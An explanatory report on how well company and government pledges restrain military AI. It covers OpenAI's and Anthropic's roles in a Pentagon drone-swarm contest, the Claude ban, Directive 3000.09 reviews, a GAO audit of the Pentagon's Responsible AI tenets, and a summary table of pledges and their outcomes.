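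OpenAI took part in a US drone swarm trial through two defense companies and limited its role. Two people familiar with the plan said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons integration or have targeting authority (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026)). This could count as a system shaped by a pledge. But The Decoder reports that several defense officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translating commands, so the Pentagon might have ended up with the same design without OpenAI's limit.

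Translating a commander's words into machine instructions can also involve judgment. Turning "left" into a change of course requires little, but if a commander says "hit the trucks by the bridge" and there are two bridges, the software that interprets the sentence helps choose the target.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also applied to the contest, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic judged that its proposal did not cross its red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it. So Google's unpublished review apparently ruled out a project that Anthropic's public limits allowed.

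On November 19 the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced. The announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), quotes a Navy SEAL who says the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The stated benefits include a lighter workload for the operator, who would direct a mixed fleet across several domains. There is no sign that Google's withdrawal delayed the program.

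### Claude after the ban

President Trump banned Anthropic's technology the day before the war with Iran began. Maven reportedly still contained Claude when the war started, although the government was about to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

That is less contradictory than it looks, because the military could not quickly remove a model its staff used every day. Hegseth's six-month deadline for the changeover passed at the end of August, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it has finished removing Claude.

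Anthropic's limits did not stop any known use of Claude in the war, and no evidence has emerged that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused permission for uses that the Pentagon might want later.

OpenAI formally replaced Claude within a day of the ban, but the actual changeover took longer, and some staff had to keep using Claude while others learned the new models. This slowed the Pentagon's switch to less restrictive suppliers but did not delay any autonomous weapon.

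### Weapons under senior review

There is no public case of officials using the senior reviews required by Directive 3000.09 to refuse a weapon, or to approve one only after changes to give people more control. These reviews should be the best place to find a weapon that a government pledge stopped. In November 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

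Congress should know more from the Pentagon's annual reports, but those do not appear to be public.

This silence does not show whether the reviewers approved every proposal or sent half of them back. They may also have had few to consider, because a service can avoid the reviews by choosing a weapon with no autonomous mode. Suppose the Army can buy a drone that waits for an operator's approval this year, or a version that picks its own targets after two rounds of review. If it buys the first, the directive has changed what soldiers carry, although there was no refusal to record.

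Some weapons makers describe this kind of restraint. Helsing reportedly chose not to let its HX-2 drone decide to attack, which would count as a redesign if the report is accurate.

### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has published better evidence about the Pentagon's broader promises. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on October 14, 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The program is based on the 2020 ethical principles and six "tenets" from a 2021 memo. The tenets cover governance, the trust of the troops who use a system, safeguards throughout a product's life, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and a trained workforce.

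GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects' tasks included identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

| What officials reported | Projects, out of ten |
|---|---|
| They had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| They had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
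| They had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project had no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The four projects without matching requirements are the most troubling, because engineers build to requirements. Unless someone writes a limit into the specification, the contractor has no duty to meet it, even if a committee discusses responsible AI every month. The three "don't know" answers also matter, because under Directive 3000.09 someone is expected to notice when a weapon meets conditions its testers did not foresee, and that is possible only with monitoring after deployment.

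Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She also said that the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction". So officials who ignored them broke no binding rule.

Officials gave practical reasons for the gaps. They wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Air Force officers can hardly judge when to overrule a model if they can't see how it works.

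The help they wanted was scarce. The Pentagon authorized ten Responsible AI positions in its central AI office in 2023, including one for an ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. It knew of 378 AI projects by then, although the services also have their own staff for this work. A council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were working on other things, such as a toolkit for generative AI. GAO surveyed officials from June 12 to August 14, 2025, so most or all of them answered while the council was not meeting. By April 2026 the Pentagon had still not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

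GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had acted on neither by October 22, NPR reports, and officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

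GAO warned that ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the true number of projects is probably above 378. The results may also be too favorable because they rest on what officials reported about their own work. None of the published findings describes a project that the Pentagon stopped or redesigned because of the tenets.

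The Pentagon has changed its definition of "Responsible AI". GAO notes that under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A supplier's insistence on more human oversight than the law requires would now conflict with that definition. Also in January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

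### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

Critics argue that companies keep a pledge only until it costs them money. Google's history fits this argument well. Its first Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, and it dropped its pledge when military AI had become a large market. OpenAI similarly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024 and was competing for Pentagon work two years later. Microsoft could stop selling some services to one Israeli unit with little effect on its revenue.

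The critics' rule describes most of these companies, but it doesn't explain Anthropic. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its Pentagon work, and it also received a ban that threatened its business with other contractors. When the Pentagon set its deadline, nobody could have known how much refusing would cost, although a skeptic could point out that Anthropic has plenty of commercial customers, some of whom may like it better for refusing.

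Pledges may still slow, shape or expose uses that they can't stop, but there is little evidence that they slow them. Nobody has shown that Google's departure delayed Maven, and the drone-swarm program continued. OpenAI's role in the swarm contest may be an example of a pledge shaping use, subject to the doubts already mentioned.

The evidence for public exposure is much better. Far fewer people would have heard of Maven in 2018 if Google's employees had not objected to it. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand a public issue, and four months later the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its defense bill. The Minab strike and other events also pushed lawmakers to act. Laws and police rules can bind every supplier, which no company can do alone.

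Replacing a company that refuses would also be harder if several refused together. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly because OpenAI, xAI and Google were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. If all four companies had insisted on Anthropic's two limits in February, Hegseth would have had to compromise, compel one of them, or use weaker models that anyone can download. OpenAI said publicly that it supported those limits, but then signed a contract that did much less to protect them.

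### Refusals that nobody hears about

The public record is a poor sample of what companies and governments do. The public learned of Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest eleven weeks after it happened, and only because somebody talked to a reporter. Google says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year, but it doesn't disclose how many it rejects on ethical grounds. When it rejects one, the official reason may be "resourcing".

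Suppose a company turns down 20 military projects in a year and breaks its pledge once. If only the breach and one refusal leak, an outsider would conclude that the company breaks its pledge half the time. Outsiders can also overestimate compliance. A company can look principled after announcing a refusal while its model does forbidden work on a classified network, where neither the company nor the press can see it.

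Journalists hear more about failures that leave victims or angry employees than about weapons that engineers quietly redesigned or surveillance tools that managers decided not to offer. The known cases are therefore good evidence that pledges can fail and that rivals often take on refused work, but they can't show how often pledges succeed. Annual counts of refused projects, or of weapons that senior officials sent back for changes, would make this much easier to estimate and would reveal few secrets.

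| Pledge | Test | Outcome | Substitute supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | The $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, 2018 | Google withdrew, partly because of the principles; it joined the replacement in 2022 and dropped the promise on weapons in 2025 | Microsoft, until the Pentagon canceled the contract |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft on face recognition, 2020 | Sales to police | Amazon and Microsoft appear to have kept their bans; IBM signed a British contract for face matching | NEC, Idemia, Clearview AI and others |
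| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Unit 8200's recordings of phone calls, 2025 | Microsoft cut off some services after press reports | Reportedly Amazon, unconfirmed |
| Google's internal ethics review | The drone-swarm contest, 2026 | Google withdrew and gave other reasons | OpenAI, Palantir, xAI and others |
| Anthropic's two limits | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand, 2026 | Anthropic refused; the Pentagon banned Claude but reportedly used it in Iran during the changeover | OpenAI within a day; eight companies by May |
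| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of autonomous weapons | No publicly known refusal or redesign | Not applicable |
| The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, 2021 | GAO's survey of ten projects | Four had no matching requirements; no project is known to have stopped | Not applicable |
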